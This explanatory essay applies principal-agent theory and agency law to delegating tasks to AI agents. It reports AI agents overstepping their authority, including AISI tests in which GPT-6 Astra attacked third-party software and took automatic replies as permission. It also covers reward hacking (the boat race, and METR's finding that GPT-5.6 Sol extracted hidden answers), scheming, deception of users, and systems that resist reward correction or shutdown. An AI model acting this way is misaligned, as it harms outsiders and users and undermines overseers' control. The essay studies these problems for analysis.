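# Principal-agent problems in delegating to AI agents, and why the classical remedies fall short

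## What a principal-agent problem is

A principal-agent problem arises when one party, the principal, hands a task to another, the agent, and cannot count on the agent to do it as the principal wants. The agent may know more than the principal, act where the principal cannot see, and have different goals. Patients face this problem with physicians, shareholders with managers, and landlords with tenants. Economists built most of the modern theory in the 1970s and 1980s, but the concern is much older. *Theory of the Firm* (Jensen and Meckling, 1976) opens with a passage in which Adam Smith doubts that company directors will watch over other people's money as carefully as their own. Lawyers and computer scientists now apply the theory to AI systems that carry out tasks for people, as the law professor Noam Kolt does in *Governing AI Agents* (2026).

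Jensen and Meckling define the principal-agent relationship as a contract under which the principal engages an agent to perform a service, which involves delegating some authority to make decisions. This authority causes the problem. A principal who dictated every step would run little risk of the agent making a bad decision, but would also gain little by delegating.

### Hidden information and hidden action

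In *The Economics of Agency* (1984), the economist Kenneth Arrow divided these problems into hidden information and hidden action, based on what the principal cannot see.

A job applicant has hidden information about her own competence, which the employer must judge from a CV and an hour of conversation. If the employer offers every applicant the wage an average one deserves, the best will tend to look elsewhere and the worst will accept. Economists call this adverse selection, a term from insurance, where charging everyone the same premium attracts the customers most likely to claim.

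Hidden action arises, for example, when an employer sees an unsupervised salesman's monthly sales but not the effort behind them. Arrow's account requires that the principal cannot observe what the agent does and that the agent's conduct influences the result without fully determining it. If effort alone determined sales, the employer could infer it from the sales figures. Because the market also affects sales, a bad month may mean a lazy salesman or a weak market, and the salesman can blame the market either way. The resulting temptation to slack is called moral hazard, a term that also comes from insurance, where a fire policy makes the owner less careful and may even give him a reason to burn the building down.

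Arrow's hidden information includes both what an applicant knows before she is hired and what an agent learns on the job, such as a factory manager's knowledge of how much the plant could produce. In the second case, the principal may watch the agent act and still not know whether the act was the right one. When the principal is choosing an agent, though, the information that matters is what the agent already knows.

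### What delegation costs

Jensen and Meckling divide the cost of delegation, which they call agency cost, into three parts. Monitoring costs are what the principal spends to control the agent's conduct. They count budget limits, pay policies and operating rules as monitoring, along with supervision, whereas Kolt uses the term only for oversight of the agent during the work and treats pay separately. Bonding costs are what the agent spends to guarantee good conduct, or compensation for bad conduct, as when a manager pays an independent auditor to vouch for the accounts. The residual loss is the monetary value of what the principal still loses because the agent's decisions differ from those that would serve the principal best.

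Jensen and Meckling define residual loss as the loss that remains after both parties have chosen the best available levels of monitoring and bonding, so it can exist even under a well-drafted contract. Supervision costs money, and later hours of it usually catch less than earlier ones. A sensible principal stops when the next hour would cost more than it saves, which leaves some divergence between the agent's decisions and the principal's interests. A perfect, costless agent would do better, but nobody can hire one, so Jensen and Meckling regard a manager's failure to maximise the value of the firm as consistent with efficiency.

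Economists distinguish the first-best outcome, which the parties would reach if the principal could see everything the agent knows and does, from the second-best outcome, which is the best they can reach when the principal cannot. Arrow's example of sharecropping shows why the two differ. A landlord who pays a fixed wage protects the tenant from the risk of bad weather but gives him no reason to work hard. A fixed rent gives the tenant every reason to work hard, since he keeps whatever he grows beyond it, but it leaves a poor man to bear all the risk of weather and prices. Sharing the crop is a compromise in which the tenant still bears some of the risk and has less reason to work hard than he would under a fixed rent.

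Suppose a good harvest is worth $100 and a bad one $40. Diligent work raises the chance of a good harvest from 40 to 80 per cent, but the tenant would need $10 to make up for the extra effort. Diligence then adds $24 to the average value of the harvest, a net gain of $14. In the first-best outcome, the tenant works hard for a flat wage and the landlord, who can better afford a bad harvest, bears the weather risk.

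If the landlord cannot see the work, the flat wage no longer ensures that the tenant works hard. Hard work costs the tenant $10 in effort and raises the chance of a good harvest by 40 percentage points, so he will do it only if a good harvest pays him at least $25 more than a bad one (40% of $25 is $10). His income now varies with the weather, and he will want higher average pay in return. If he wants $3 more, the gain from diligence falls from $14 to $11. If he wants more than $14, the landlord does better to pay the flat wage and accept careless work, and the harvest he forgoes is a residual loss. No contract can recover that loss as long as the landlord can observe only the harvest.

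Hidden information causes a shortfall too. Arrow considers a monopoly, such as a telephone company, that serves heavy and light users and cannot tell them apart. (The customers count as the agents here, because they know which type they are.) If the company charges everything a large package is worth to heavy users, they will buy the small package instead. So it must leave them a discount, which it can reduce by making the small package a little smaller than would be efficient. The first small cut costs the company almost nothing, because the last units were worth barely more to light users than they cost to supply, but it makes the small package noticeably less attractive to heavy users. The company's profit rises and light users get too little. Arrow considers this typical of hidden information, where the best schedule the principal can offer differs from the first-best at all but one point.

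### Four classical remedies

Principals have four standard remedies, and they fall roughly in order of time.

1. **Screening** comes before the choice of agent. The principal checks references, sets tests, or offers a menu of terms from which people choose in a way that reveals what they know about themselves. An insurer that offers a lower premium with a higher deductible attracts customers who expect few claims.
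2. **Incentives** come before the work. The principal ties the agent's reward to the result, through a commission, a bonus or a share of the profit.
3. **Monitoring** takes place during the work, through supervision, audits and progress reports.
4. **Sanctions** follow the work. The principal dismisses the agent, sues for damages or imposes a penalty, and other people may refuse to deal with the agent again.

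Kolt lists the last three as incentive design, monitoring and enforcement. Screening comes from the economics of hidden information and is the only one of the four that deals mainly with the risk of choosing the wrong agent; the others mostly address hidden action. The sequence is loose, because a penalty that the agent foresees already works as an incentive, and Kolt mentions financial penalties under both incentive design and enforcement. The remedies also assume that the agent has a record to check, wants that pay can satisfy, a pace of work that a supervisor can follow, and something to lose.

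Even among humans, practice differs considerably from the models. Arrow considered the physician-patient relationship an almost perfect example of the theory. Because the patient cannot judge the physician's diligence, the theory implies that the fee should depend on the patient's recovery, although in practice it doesn't. Malpractice liability gives physicians a small financial stake in the outcome, but Arrow gave more weight to reputation and to the professional ethics that physicians learn in training. He named three things that the models of his day left out: the cost of writing, understanding and verifying a complicated contract; superiors' evaluations on criteria nobody could have stated in advance; and social rewards and penalties. If he was right, much of what keeps human agents in line lies outside the contract.

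### Agency in economics and in law

Lawyers use the word "agent" more narrowly than economists do. In economic theory, almost anyone whose choices affect another person's welfare can qualify, and Arrow even treats a careless driver as the agent of the person he injures. The judge-made common law reserves the term for a relationship in which one person agrees to have another act on his behalf and under his control, and the other consents. The Restatement (Third) of Agency, the American Law Institute's 2006 statement of the doctrine and Kolt's main legal authority, does not recognise true agency between shareholders and directors, which economists treat as a standard case. The legal relationship carries duties, including loyalty, honesty and obedience to lawful instructions. The common law is thus the better guide to what the agent owes the principal, though economic theory better explains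 why delegation goes wrong. *Agency Revisited* (Casadesus-Masanell and Spulber, 2007) argues that the legal remedy for breach of duty can produce the same efficient outcome as full information. That would close the gap between second-best and first-best, but only where a court can establish the breach and the agent can compensate the principal for it.

The Restatement classes computer programs as instruments of the people who use them, not as agents, though it says this holds "at present". Kolt therefore uses the vocabulary and principles of agency law to analyse AI agents and leaves aside whether the law itself applies to them.

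### AI agents and the retail example

Kolt defines an AI agent as an AI system with the technical capacity to plan and execute complex tasks with only limited human involvement. Its central component is a language model, a program trained on very large amounts of text to produce text. Developers add planning routines, memory and tools to the model. Planning routines break a large task into smaller ones. Memory, usually an external database, stores information for later steps. Tools connect the system to other software, so that it can query a search engine, read a company's private data or make a payment with the user's credentials. These tools account for much of the difference between an agent and a chatbot. Kolt observes that an AI agent can run a fraudulent email campaign, whereas a chatbot can explain how to run one.

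The range of work that people hand to AI agents has grown quickly. OpenAI's first AI agent, Operator, released in January 2025, used a web browser to order groceries, reserve restaurant tables and book flights. Kolt's examples from business include managing a whole sales pipeline, piloting new products and interviewing customers for feedback. LinkedIn has introduced AI assistants for hiring, and the payments company Stripe has built a framework for transactions among AI agents. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (Tomašev, Franklin and Osindero, 2026), a paper from Google DeepMind, describes uses from personal assistants to automated workflows inside companies. In many of these systems, one agent already splits up the job and passes the parts to specialised subagents, although the division of labour is mostly fixed in advance. Both that paper and *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni,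 Padmaja K and Gnana Chaithra D, 2026), a teaching text from October, treat handing work to AI as a principal-agent problem.

Kolt's central illustration comes from Mustafa Suleyman, a co-founder of DeepMind who now heads Microsoft AI. In 2023 Suleyman proposed a "modern Turing test" as a successor to the original, which tests whether a machine can pass for human in conversation. The machine would have to turn $100,000 into $1 million. According to Fortune (2023), it would need to devise an original product, draw up an e-commerce business plan, find manufacturers and list the item for sale. Suleyman wanted to measure whether a machine could do this. Kolt turns the test into an instruction from a user (the principal) to an AI agent: "make $1 million on a retail web platform in a few months", starting from $100,000. He then asks how the agent should go about it.

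The instruction leaves most decisions open. It does not specify the platform, the kinds of transaction the agent may enter into, the customers it may target or the marketing methods it may use. Kolt also asks whether the agent must report to the user or seek consent, when and how often it must do so, and whether it may pass parts of the work to other agents, human or artificial. There are other gaps. The $1 million could be revenue or profit, and a shop can reach $1 million in revenue while losing money. The user has not indicated how much of the $100,000 the agent may risk on one product, or whether they would prefer $600,000 earned honestly to $1 million earned with fake customer reviews. "A few months" is not a definite deadline. The instruction also does not specify who should pay if a product injures a buyer. Economists call an agreement with gaps like these an incomplete contract.

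## Which agency problems AI agents reproduce

An incomplete instruction does little harm if the agent fills the gaps as the principal would have done. Human agents often fail to, and over the centuries the common law has developed duties that deal with the usual ways of failing. Kolt groups these failures under information, authority and loyalty, and asks whether AI agents bring each of them back. (He also discusses subagents, whose appointment raises the same questions again at one remove.)

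### Information and the duty to disclose

An employer can misjudge an applicant before hiring him and misjudge his work afterwards. Agency costs usually rise with the complexity of the task, and they are higher still when the employer could not have done the work herself.

The law puts the burden of disclosure on the agent. Under the Restatement, an agent must make a reasonable effort to tell the principal facts that the agent knows or should know, if the agent knows the principal would want them or if they are material to the agent's duties. The agent must also disclose any breaches of duty and, in a dispute, show that the disclosure was sufficient. The agent also has a wider duty to be honest with the principal and with third parties.

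A user who takes on an AI agent is in much the same position as the employer. Beforehand, she cannot easily find out whether a general-purpose assistant can run a shop, and she can learn little about this from its good record at booking flights. Afterwards, she can check the takings on a bank statement, but not whether the agent misled customers to earn them. Kolt points out that a goal that is hard to write into a performance measure in advance is likely to be just as hard to check later. A job applicant usually has a fair idea of how good she is, but with an AI agent, the developer that tested it may know the most about its abilities, and perhaps nobody knows how well it will do a new kind of task.

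The duty of disclosure is harder to apply to AI agents, because it depends on what the agent knows or should know. Kolt says that what an AI agent "knows", and whether it reports that knowledge accurately, are open scientific questions. One study he cites, by Miles Turpin and colleagues, found that language models' explanations of their answers can misrepresent how the models produced them. An agent's own account of its work is therefore weak evidence that it has left nothing out. Relying on what the agent "should know" partly avoids this problem. Ian Ayres and Jack Balkin, whom Kolt also cites, argue that the law can apply objective standards to harm involving AI agents without looking for an intention inside the program. A court could then ask what a competent shop manager would have told the owner, without having to decide what the software knew.

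Language models can already deceive and manipulate people, sometimes by withholding information and sometimes by telling users what they want to hear. In 2006 Deborah DeMott, the reporter for the Restatement, compared software agents to a typewriter, a calculator or a fax machine, none of which can lie. Kolt considers such descriptions out of date.

### Authority and the limits of an instruction

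An agent can usually do more than he is allowed to do. For example, an assistant who carries the company credit card could use it to buy himself a holiday. Agency law therefore defines the agent's authority carefully. He must obey lawful instructions and stay within the authority granted to him, which extends to acts "necessary or incidental" to the principal's objectives. Where the instructions are unclear, he must reasonably infer what the principal wants, and sometimes he must ask.

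DeMott observes that a principal may deliberately leave her instructions vague because she expects a trained agent to judge the matter better when the time comes. An agent who checks every decision with her also gives her back the work she delegated.

These rules settle much of what the agent may do when instructed to make $1 million on a retail platform. Opening a seller's account, buying stock and paying for advertising are incidental to running a shop, so the agent needs no separate permission for them. Selling counterfeits is unlawful, so the user cannot authorise it. A reasonable reader would also take the $100,000 as the most the user is willing to put in, which rules out borrowing another $200,000 in her name.

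The law is less helpful with lawful conduct that the user might dislike, such as advertising expensive gadgets to people in debt. Kolt thinks a simple rule against illegal conduct is useful but expects AI agents to also need subtler rules of interpretation. He discusses training agents to be uncertain about their principal's goals, which would make them more likely to ask, and having a duty of loyalty govern whatever discretion remains.

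Cybersecurity tests have shown that AI agents can overstep limits nobody stated. In one test, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, authorised agents running on OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol to attack simulated networks. AISI left internet access on, partly so that the agents could download tools, but did not tell them which uses were allowed. According to OpenAI, the model took two unsanctioned actions while looking for a way into the networks, and AISI identified the missing instruction as a possible contributing cause.

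In September 2026 AISI published a simulation that measures how often agents overstep in this way (Souly, Fronsdal and colleagues, 2026, *Evaluating Whether GPT-6 Astra Performs Unsanctioned Supply-Chain Attacks*). The researchers gave AI agents difficult security challenges with a specified target. Earlier attempts had failed, and the internet appeared to be accessible. Other AI models simulated the environment, so no real system was at risk. The researchers counted how often an agent attempted a supply-chain attack, which means tampering with software that the target relies on. In these scenarios, the software belonged to outsiders who had no part in the test. The researchers also switched off the safeguards that OpenAI uses to block such activity, to see how the model behaved without them.

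Help Net Security's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra ran supply chain attacks despite being told not to* (2026) gives the rates as 29.2 per cent of runs for GPT-6 Astra, 6.3 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol and zero for the older GPT-5.5, which AISI tested on fewer scenarios. The headline overstates the instructions in those runs, which listed the permitted networks but did not expressly exclude everything else. Souly and colleagues then added an express exclusion to the ten scenarios in which GPT-6 Astra had overreached most in early tests. Runs in which the model acted against outsiders fell from 26 of 50 to 4 of 49. Much of the overreach thus came from how the model interpreted its instructions, and clearer drafting can reduce it. Interpretation less easily explains the four remaining runs, or the cases in which GPT-6 Astra attacked a target after classing it as out of scope in its written reasoning.

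The simulation also bears on the duty to seek clarification. In the ten scenarios, GPT-6 Astra asked for permission to take a specific action in 82 per cent of runs, while the other two models never asked. It could receive only an automatic message telling it to go on and use its best judgement. In 44 per cent of runs it treated this message as permission, sometimes after remarking that the message was probably automatic. The Restatement calls for a reasonable inference about what the principal wants, and a stock reply to a question nobody has read is poor evidence of that. Training agents to ask for permission will therefore protect the principal only if someone reads and answers their requests.

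None of these rates estimates how often GPT-6 Astra oversteps in ordinary use. AISI modelled the scenarios on past incidents and designed them to draw out this behaviour, and Souly and colleagues believe that the model's awareness of being in a simulation may account for some of it. But some runs reached their limit partway through an attack, so longer runs might have produced higher rates. In its safety overview of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI ranks the models the other way round, describing Astra as better than GPT-5.6 Sol at staying within its authorised scope. Both rankings could be right, since they come from different tests. But a customer asking which model keeps to its instructions would get opposite answers from the developer and the government's testers, which is another example of the hidden information problem.

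### Loyalty without self-interest

A human agent can follow every instruction and still cheat. A restaurant's buyer may choose the fishmonger who gives him a cut, at a price the owner has no reason to question. The duty of loyalty addresses such cases by requiring the agent to act for the principal's benefit in everything connected with the relationship. He may not take a material benefit from deals he makes for her, support the other side in them, compete with her, or use her property or confidential information for his own purposes or anyone else's. The duty also lets the principal write shorter instructions, because she need not foresee and forbid every way he might exploit a gap in them.

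All this presupposes an agent with interests of his own, and Kolt finds only limited, though growing, evidence that current AI agents have any. *Multi-Agent Systems Should be Treated as Principal-Agent Problems* (2026) takes a stronger view, citing recent evidence that agents built on language models acquire goals such as self-preservation and will deceive people or other agents, which AI researchers call scheming. It also argues that economists had already defined some of the kinds of scheming that have recently been given new names. If that is right, AI agents are more like the self-interested agent in textbooks than Kolt assumes.

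An AI agent with no interests of its own may still fail its user, because the companies that build the most advanced agents do have interests. Kolt concludes that AI agents do not by default show the "single-minded loyalty" that the law expects of human agents, "[a]t least not to their users". An agent might, for example, use a customer's confidential information to create personalised marketing or train new models that she never asked for. Similarly, if the developer of a shopping agent earns a commission from certain shops and trains the agent to favour them, the agent will steer its user towards those shops even if it has nothing to gain.

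*When Intelligence Becomes Agency* (Ferreira, 2026) distinguishes the principal from the agent's owner, the party that keeps it running and can shut it down. If a vendor runs an agent for a customer, she can withdraw its authority to act for her, but that gives her no say in how the vendor trains it. The nearest human equivalent is perhaps a financial adviser whose employer rewards him for selling its own funds. His client can at least ask how the employer pays him. An AI agent is not paid, so its user has no commission to ask about and may never learn that a conflict of interest exists.

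Phelps and Ranson's *Of Models and Tin-Men* (2023) reports a related conflict in an early experiment with shopping agents. Agents built on OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 both overrode their principal's objectives in a simple online shopping task. GPT-3.5 responded in a more nuanced way to changes in who knew what, while GPT-4 adhered more rigidly to its earlier alignment training. Both models are long out of date, and the experiment did not test whether a developer's commercial interests influence what an agent buys. But it does suggest that earlier training can outweigh the user's wishes, and a commercial bias introduced in training could do the same.

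Overriding the user is not always disloyal. The common law requires agents to obey only lawful instructions, and a developer does nothing wrong by training its agent to refuse to commit fraud. But training can also make the agent prefer a shop run by the developer's partner, and a user who sees only the result may be unable to tell whether the agent overrode them for ethical or commercial reasons.

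Kolt describes several ways of translating loyalty into rules for AI agents. A duty of disclosure would require them to tell users about facts that might create a conflict of interest, and a duty of confidentiality would forbid them to reveal information against the user's interests. He also adapts a proposal from privacy law, a presumption of disloyalty, under which an agent would have to explain how its actions served the user. The presumption would work only as well as the explanations, which Turpin and colleagues found can be unfaithful. On some level, Kolt writes, translating loyalty into rules is the AI alignment problem, that of building AI agents that pursue their goals reliably and safely.

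### How far the economics carries over

The legal comparison shows that AI agents reproduce familiar kinds of problem, but not how serious those problems will become as the agents grow more capable. There is a long-running argument about what economists' models imply on this question.

The argument depends on agency rent, which is what an agent gains because the principal cannot see everything he knows and does. The tenant farmer in the earlier example will work hard only if a good harvest pays him at least $25 more than a bad one. Suppose he has no other offer, does not mind risk and is too poor to pay the landlord anything. The least the landlord can offer for hard work is then $25 after a good harvest and nothing after a bad one. Hard work gives the farmer an 80 per cent chance of the $25, or $20 on average, and costs him $10 in effort. A landlord who could watch him work would need to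 pay only $10, so the other $10 is rent.

The landlord still gains by paying for hard work, keeping $68 of an average harvest worth $88, compared with $64 from careless work at no pay. The rent differs from a residual loss because it moves $10 from landlord to tenant without shrinking the harvest.

In *Agency Failure AI Apocalypse?*, the economist Robin Hanson used this literature to argue against the AI researcher Paul Christiano's account of a gradual loss of human control. In that account, AI systems become very good at pursuing goals that are easy to measure, such as profits or a low number of complaints to the police, while people become less able to get what they actually want from companies and police forces. Some systems also come to seek influence, and once they are entrenched, people may lose control abruptly. Hanson read this as a prediction that rents and other agency failures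 would grow so fast with AI's abilities that people would end up worse off, and he knew of nothing in the academic literature that supported it.

Hanson expects rents to grow roughly in line with the activity that produces them. If the farm and every figure doubled, the tenant's rent would rise to $20, but the landlord's takings would double as well. He also notes that economists usually model agents as perfectly rational, and so in effect infinitely smart, yet these models still tend to produce modest rents. The conditions identified in the literature as making delegation harder include hidden actions, noisy results, and agents who are hard to replace or can easily coordinate with one another, but not greater intelligence, other things being equal. Hanson doubts that a twelve-year-old monarch would do better with stupid advisers.

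It is therefore fair to ask anyone who thinks intelligence alone makes an agent a bad choice to explain what is special about AI. But the point about perfect rationality is weaker than it seems, because the same models usually assume that the principal is perfectly rational too. Alexis Carlier and Tom Davidson, who replied to Hanson in 2020, searched for models in which the principal is less rational than the agent and found two papers. Hanson's example of the young monarch does involve agents cleverer than the principal, but it rests on his intuition about how the reign would go.

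Carlier and Davidson also thought that Hanson had misread Christiano, and they asked Christiano about it. He answered that his scenario does not need unusually large rents. AI systems would collectively grow rich on ordinary ones, and people might well grow richer too. The danger would come later, from what the systems did with their share of influence. He compared this to the rise of China, which he thinks makes Americans better off in absolute terms unless conflict follows. Agency models calculate how much an agent can extract from the principal but leave out what the agent does with it afterwards. Judged only by his fee, a regent who governed well for a modest sum would be a success even if he refused to give up the throne when the young king came of age.

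Their other argument concerns accidents, in which a very capable system reaches its goal by a means nobody considered. Almost all principal-agent models assume that the principal knows every action open to the agent, even if she cannot see which one he takes. The computer scientist Stuart Russell imagines a machine that has to reverse the acidification of the oceans. It invents a catalyst that does so, but the reaction uses up a quarter of the oxygen in the atmosphere. Anyone who knew about the catalyst would have forbidden it. A model that assumes the principal has this knowledge excludes such accidents, so the modest rents it predicts are not evidence that they are unlikely.

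The economist Daniel Garrett, whom Carlier and Davidson consulted, agreed that the literature does not rule out perverse outcomes of this kind. They doubted that a more elaborate model would help, because the disaster would follow directly from whichever action the modeller chose to hide from the principal. Economic theory neither predicts catastrophe from capable AI agents nor gives grounds for ruling it out.

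Most of the models also assume that courts will enforce the contract. Carlier and Davidson found this plausible for AI systems about as capable as people, and argued that users would soon stop using agents they could not hold to an agreement. That seems optimistic, since users would first have to notice the breach, which hidden action often prevents.

Agency theory is more informative about everyday delegation, although it gives no single answer about the size of the rents. Rents tend to rise as tasks become more complex and harder to monitor, which suggests they will grow as people delegate more difficult work. Competition lowers them, and developers can copy an AI agent far more cheaply than anyone can train another human expert. A principal with many similar agents to choose from can pick the one with the smallest rent, but this helps less if all of them are copies of one model and share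 its hidden faults.

An AI agent earns no wage, so it would have to take any rent in another form, such as computing power it could use for its own goals. If it has no goals of its own, the company that built it is more likely to gain from the user's ignorance.

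## Why instructions and reward functions leave gaps

An AI agent can fail the people it works for even if its developer has no commercial stake in what it does. A human agent brings his own interests to the job, but according to *Relative Principals, Pluralistic Alignment, and the Structural Value Alignment Problem* (2026), an AI agent has no inherent values, only the objectives that people program into it. Conflict can still arise because nobody can specify those objectives completely and correctly.

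Developers specify much of what they want through a reward function, the rule that scores a system's behaviour during training. Training makes high-scoring behaviour more likely. OpenAI once trained a system to play a boat-racing video game, using the game's points as the reward. The system learned to score highly by circling a group of targets that gave points, and it never finished the race.

In *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment*, Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield (2018) call a reward function misspecified when it differs from what the people concerned value. They argue that economists and lawyers have long studied the same problem in incomplete contracts.

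### The complete contingent contract

The theory starts from an ideal, the complete contingent contract, which is an enforceable agreement that fixes the agent's reward for every action in every state of the world. With such a contract, a shop owner could set her manager's pay for every sale, refund and late delivery in any market, so that the choices that paid him most also served her best.

Real contracts fall short of this even when they look complete. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield give the example of a promise to deliver 100 pounds of peas next Tuesday for $200. The parties presumably do not mean to require the seller to deliver after a hurricane has destroyed the crop, or the buyer to pay for rotten peas. Even if they wrote in both exceptions, the contract would still not cover other problems, such as a closed bridge.

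A perfect reward function would likewise have to give the right score to every action in every state. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield pair the reasons contracts fall short with reasons reward functions do.

| Why contracts are incomplete | Why reward functions are misspecified |
|---|---|
| The parties cannot think of every contingency | The designers cannot either, and the system causes side effects |
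| Working out and drafting more terms costs too much | More engineering and design cost too much |
| Nobody can describe a term clearly or prove a breach of it | Nobody yet knows how to make a system learn the reward |
| The parties plan to renegotiate | The designers plan to revise the reward |
| The parties leave disputes for a third party to settle | The designers leave gaps for a third party to fill |
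| A party gains strategically from a gap | Designers hide information from the system, or the system tries to preserve its reward |

A shop manager's contract may not mention product recalls because neither side thought of them. Likewise, OpenAI's designers did not foresee that a boat would go round in circles. A robot that learned to carry boxes across an empty room may also knock over a vase that someone later puts in its way.

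People also leave some gaps knowingly. A retailer and a supplier may omit a clause on port strikes because the lawyers would cost more than the companies expect to lose from strikes. A developer may pay people to score its shop agent's answers in only five languages, even though it knows the agent will answer complaints in forty.

Some useful terms are left out because nobody can make them work. An employer might like to pay a salesman for being considerate, but no court could measure how considerate he was. For AI systems, the obstacle is an unsolved learning problem. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield note that a developer can reasonably reward a self-driving car for arriving quickly without speeding or crashing, but will struggle to reward it for accommodating other drivers.

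Leaving a gap can also be the better choice. A landlord and a shopkeeper may fix the rent for only two years because they will know more about the street by then. A developer may release an agent with a rough reward function and revise it after seeing how people use the agent, though it must weigh what it will learn against the harm the agent may do in the meantime. Parties to a contract may write "reasonable" and leave a judge to apply the word to facts the parties cannot yet know. A developer could similarly adjust the reward to match an outside panel's decisions about which sales tactics count as manipulative.

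The parallel is weakest for strategic behaviour. A supplier who expects his costs to fall may avoid discussing price changes, because raising the subject would reveal what he knows. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield concede that machines do not bargain with their designers in this way, but offer two looser counterparts. Designers sometimes hide information about the training setting from a system so that what it learns in a simulator will carry over to real objects. A more advanced robot might withhold information from people who were about to change its reward. Neither case is much like a negotiation. In the simulator only the designer acts strategically, and the robot would have no motive to withhold information unless it already had a reason to protect its reward.

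The other pairs are convincing, and they support the paper's main claim that misspecification is "routine, predictable, and largely unavoidable". They do not show how large the gap will be for a given system or how much harm it will do.

Developers of language models no longer write most of the reward by hand. *Societal Alignment Frameworks Can Improve LLM Alignment* (Stańczak, Meade and colleagues, 2025) describes the usual method. People compare two answers to the same prompt and pick the better one. A second model, the reward model, learns to give each answer a score that fits those choices. If the two answers score r₁ and r₂, the method estimates the probability that people prefer the first as exp(r₁) / (exp(r₁) + exp(r₂)). An answer that scores one point higher than the other should therefore be chosen about 73 per cent of the time. The developer then trains the language model to produce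 answers that score well.

This spares the designers from listing everything they value, but the reward model learns only from the comparisons people made. If people tended to pick longer answers, the reward model may reward length itself, and the language model will learn to be wordy even when a short answer would help more. Stańczak and colleagues regard the arrangement as an incomplete contract between the developer and the model. The user's instruction also has gaps, and how the agent fills them depends partly on a reward the user never saw.

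### Weakly and strongly strategic AI

Training follows the reward function as written, even where that differs from what the designer meant. An AI agent can therefore conflict with its designer, even though the designer chose its goal and it seems not to need the incentives that a human agent in the textbooks does. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield argue that the two are then in a strategic game, in which each does well by its own measure even if the other does worse. They call such an AI system weakly strategic. OpenAI's boat-racing agent is an example, because it collected points at the expense of the race without any ill will towards OpenAI. The conflict would disappear if the designer could give the agent the true human utility function, a solution they compare to selling a firm to its manager.

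A strongly strategic system would also act to keep its reward function from being corrected. It might rewrite the function, alter its hardware, manipulate people or evade shutdown. OpenAI's programmers could change how they scored the boat. A strongly strategic system steering the boat would have a reason to stop them, because a boat that finishes races collects fewer points from targets.

Human agents can also make a change of plan expensive. A builder under contract for a shop can ask for more money before he agrees to build a warehouse instead, and the original contract is the starting point for that negotiation. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield suggest that designers may similarly have to "buy out" a strongly strategic system, and that they should choose its first reward function with this in mind. The system might be easier to correct if it treats its reward function as an uncertain estimate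 of what people want, because it then has a reason to accept their corrections.

They describe this part of their analysis as speculative and do not claim to know whether such systems will appear. The analysis is also harder to apply to language models, because they do not use a reward function after training. Training leaves them with tendencies that need not amount to a drive to maximise the score. The strategic description fits best when an agent is still working towards something measurable, such as passing software tests.

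### What an omitted attribute costs

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell (2021), in *Consequences of Misaligned AI*, ask when an incomplete reward function leaves the principal, here the system's designer, worse off than before the agent started. In their model, the designer cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so the agent can raise one attribute indefinitely only by lowering another, and each attribute has a minimum value. The reward function counts some of the attributes but not all. The agent raises its reward step by step for as long as it can.

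Their first theorem is that if this process settles at a final state, every omitted attribute will be at its minimum. If one were still above its minimum, the agent could lower it a little, use the freed resources to raise an attribute that the reward counts, and score higher, so the process would not have settled yet. The agent does this because lowering an omitted attribute frees resources without reducing its score, so it need not dislike the attribute.

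For example, suppose a shop has $10,000 a month to divide between advertising and product safety tests. Call the amounts a and b, in thousands of dollars, so that a + b = 10. The owner's value is √a + √b, so each extra thousand spent on either item is worth less to her than the one before. She starts with a = 2 and gives an AI agent a reward that depends only on a.

| Advertising (a) | Safety tests (b) | Agent's reward (√a) | Owner's value (√a + √b) |
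|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 8 | 1.41 | 4.24 |
| 5 | 5 | 2.24 | 4.47 |
| 8 | 2 | 2.83 | 4.24 |
| 10 | 0 | 3.16 | 3.16 |

The agent helps at first, because the shop was spending too little on advertising. Beyond a = 5 it does harm, and by a = 8 the owner has lost everything she gained. The reward rises throughout, so she can't tell from the agent's score when to stop.

Leaving an attribute out does more damage here than giving it too little weight. If the reward were 2√a + √b, which counts advertising double, the agent would stop at a = 8, leaving the owner no worse off than when she started. Economists have studied a similar distortion in jobs where the employer can measure only some of the tasks, and *Reward Hacking as Equilibrium under Finite Evaluation* (2026) applies their models to AI.

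Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's second theorem assumes that, for any level of value, the set of feasible states that reach that level is compact. Roughly, this means that pushing the world far enough in any direction makes it either impossible or undesirable. If an omitted attribute can also fall low enough, the designer can end up worse off by any amount, regardless of which attributes she included or how the agent optimises.

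The shop owner's loss is limited because safety testing cannot fall below zero, and at zero her value is still 3.16, about a quarter less than at the start. If her value were ln a + ln b instead, it would begin at 2.77, peak at 3.22 and then fall without limit as testing approached zero. It would be −2.30 with $10 a month left for tests and −6.91 with ten cents. The theorem therefore gives the most reason to worry about things that people cannot do without.

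One remedy Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider is to have the agent leave every omitted attribute unchanged. Any gain in reward is then a real gain, but the designer can seldom list everything she left out. The rule can also be too strict. The shop spends its whole budget from the start, so an agent that isn't allowed to change the testing budget can do nothing.

The other remedy is to keep changing the reward. The owner could reward advertising until a = 5 and then stop the agent. This fails in the worst case, where an agent might destroy a great deal of safety for a tiny gain in advertising, and the only sure protection is to switch it off immediately. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell therefore assume an agent that wastes no resources. Regular changes to the reward can then guarantee improvement, provided that the agent affects the world slowly enough for people to react and does not obstruct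 changes to its reward, as a strongly strategic agent would.

The theorems describe an agent that optimises one fixed reward as far as it can. Developers revise reward functions and most tasks end, so a real agent may stop while its principal is still better off than at the start.

### Evidence that agents exploit the gap

Reward hacking occurs when an AI system gets a high score by exploiting a weakness in the scoring instead of doing the task. In June 2026, METR (2026), a non-profit that tests AI models, tried to estimate GPT-5.6 Sol's time horizon, which is the length of task, measured in human working time, that a model completes half the time. It found so much reward hacking that it could not produce a reliable measurement. Transformer's *GPT-5.6 cheats so much its testers couldn’t measure it* describes a suite of more than 100 coding tasks that take people between a few minutes and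 a day.

METR considers a model to be cheating when it exploits bugs in the test environment or uses a strategy the task forbids. In one task, GPT-5.6 Sol extracted hidden source code that detailed the expected answer. In another, it included exploits in its interim submissions to reveal information about the hidden tests.

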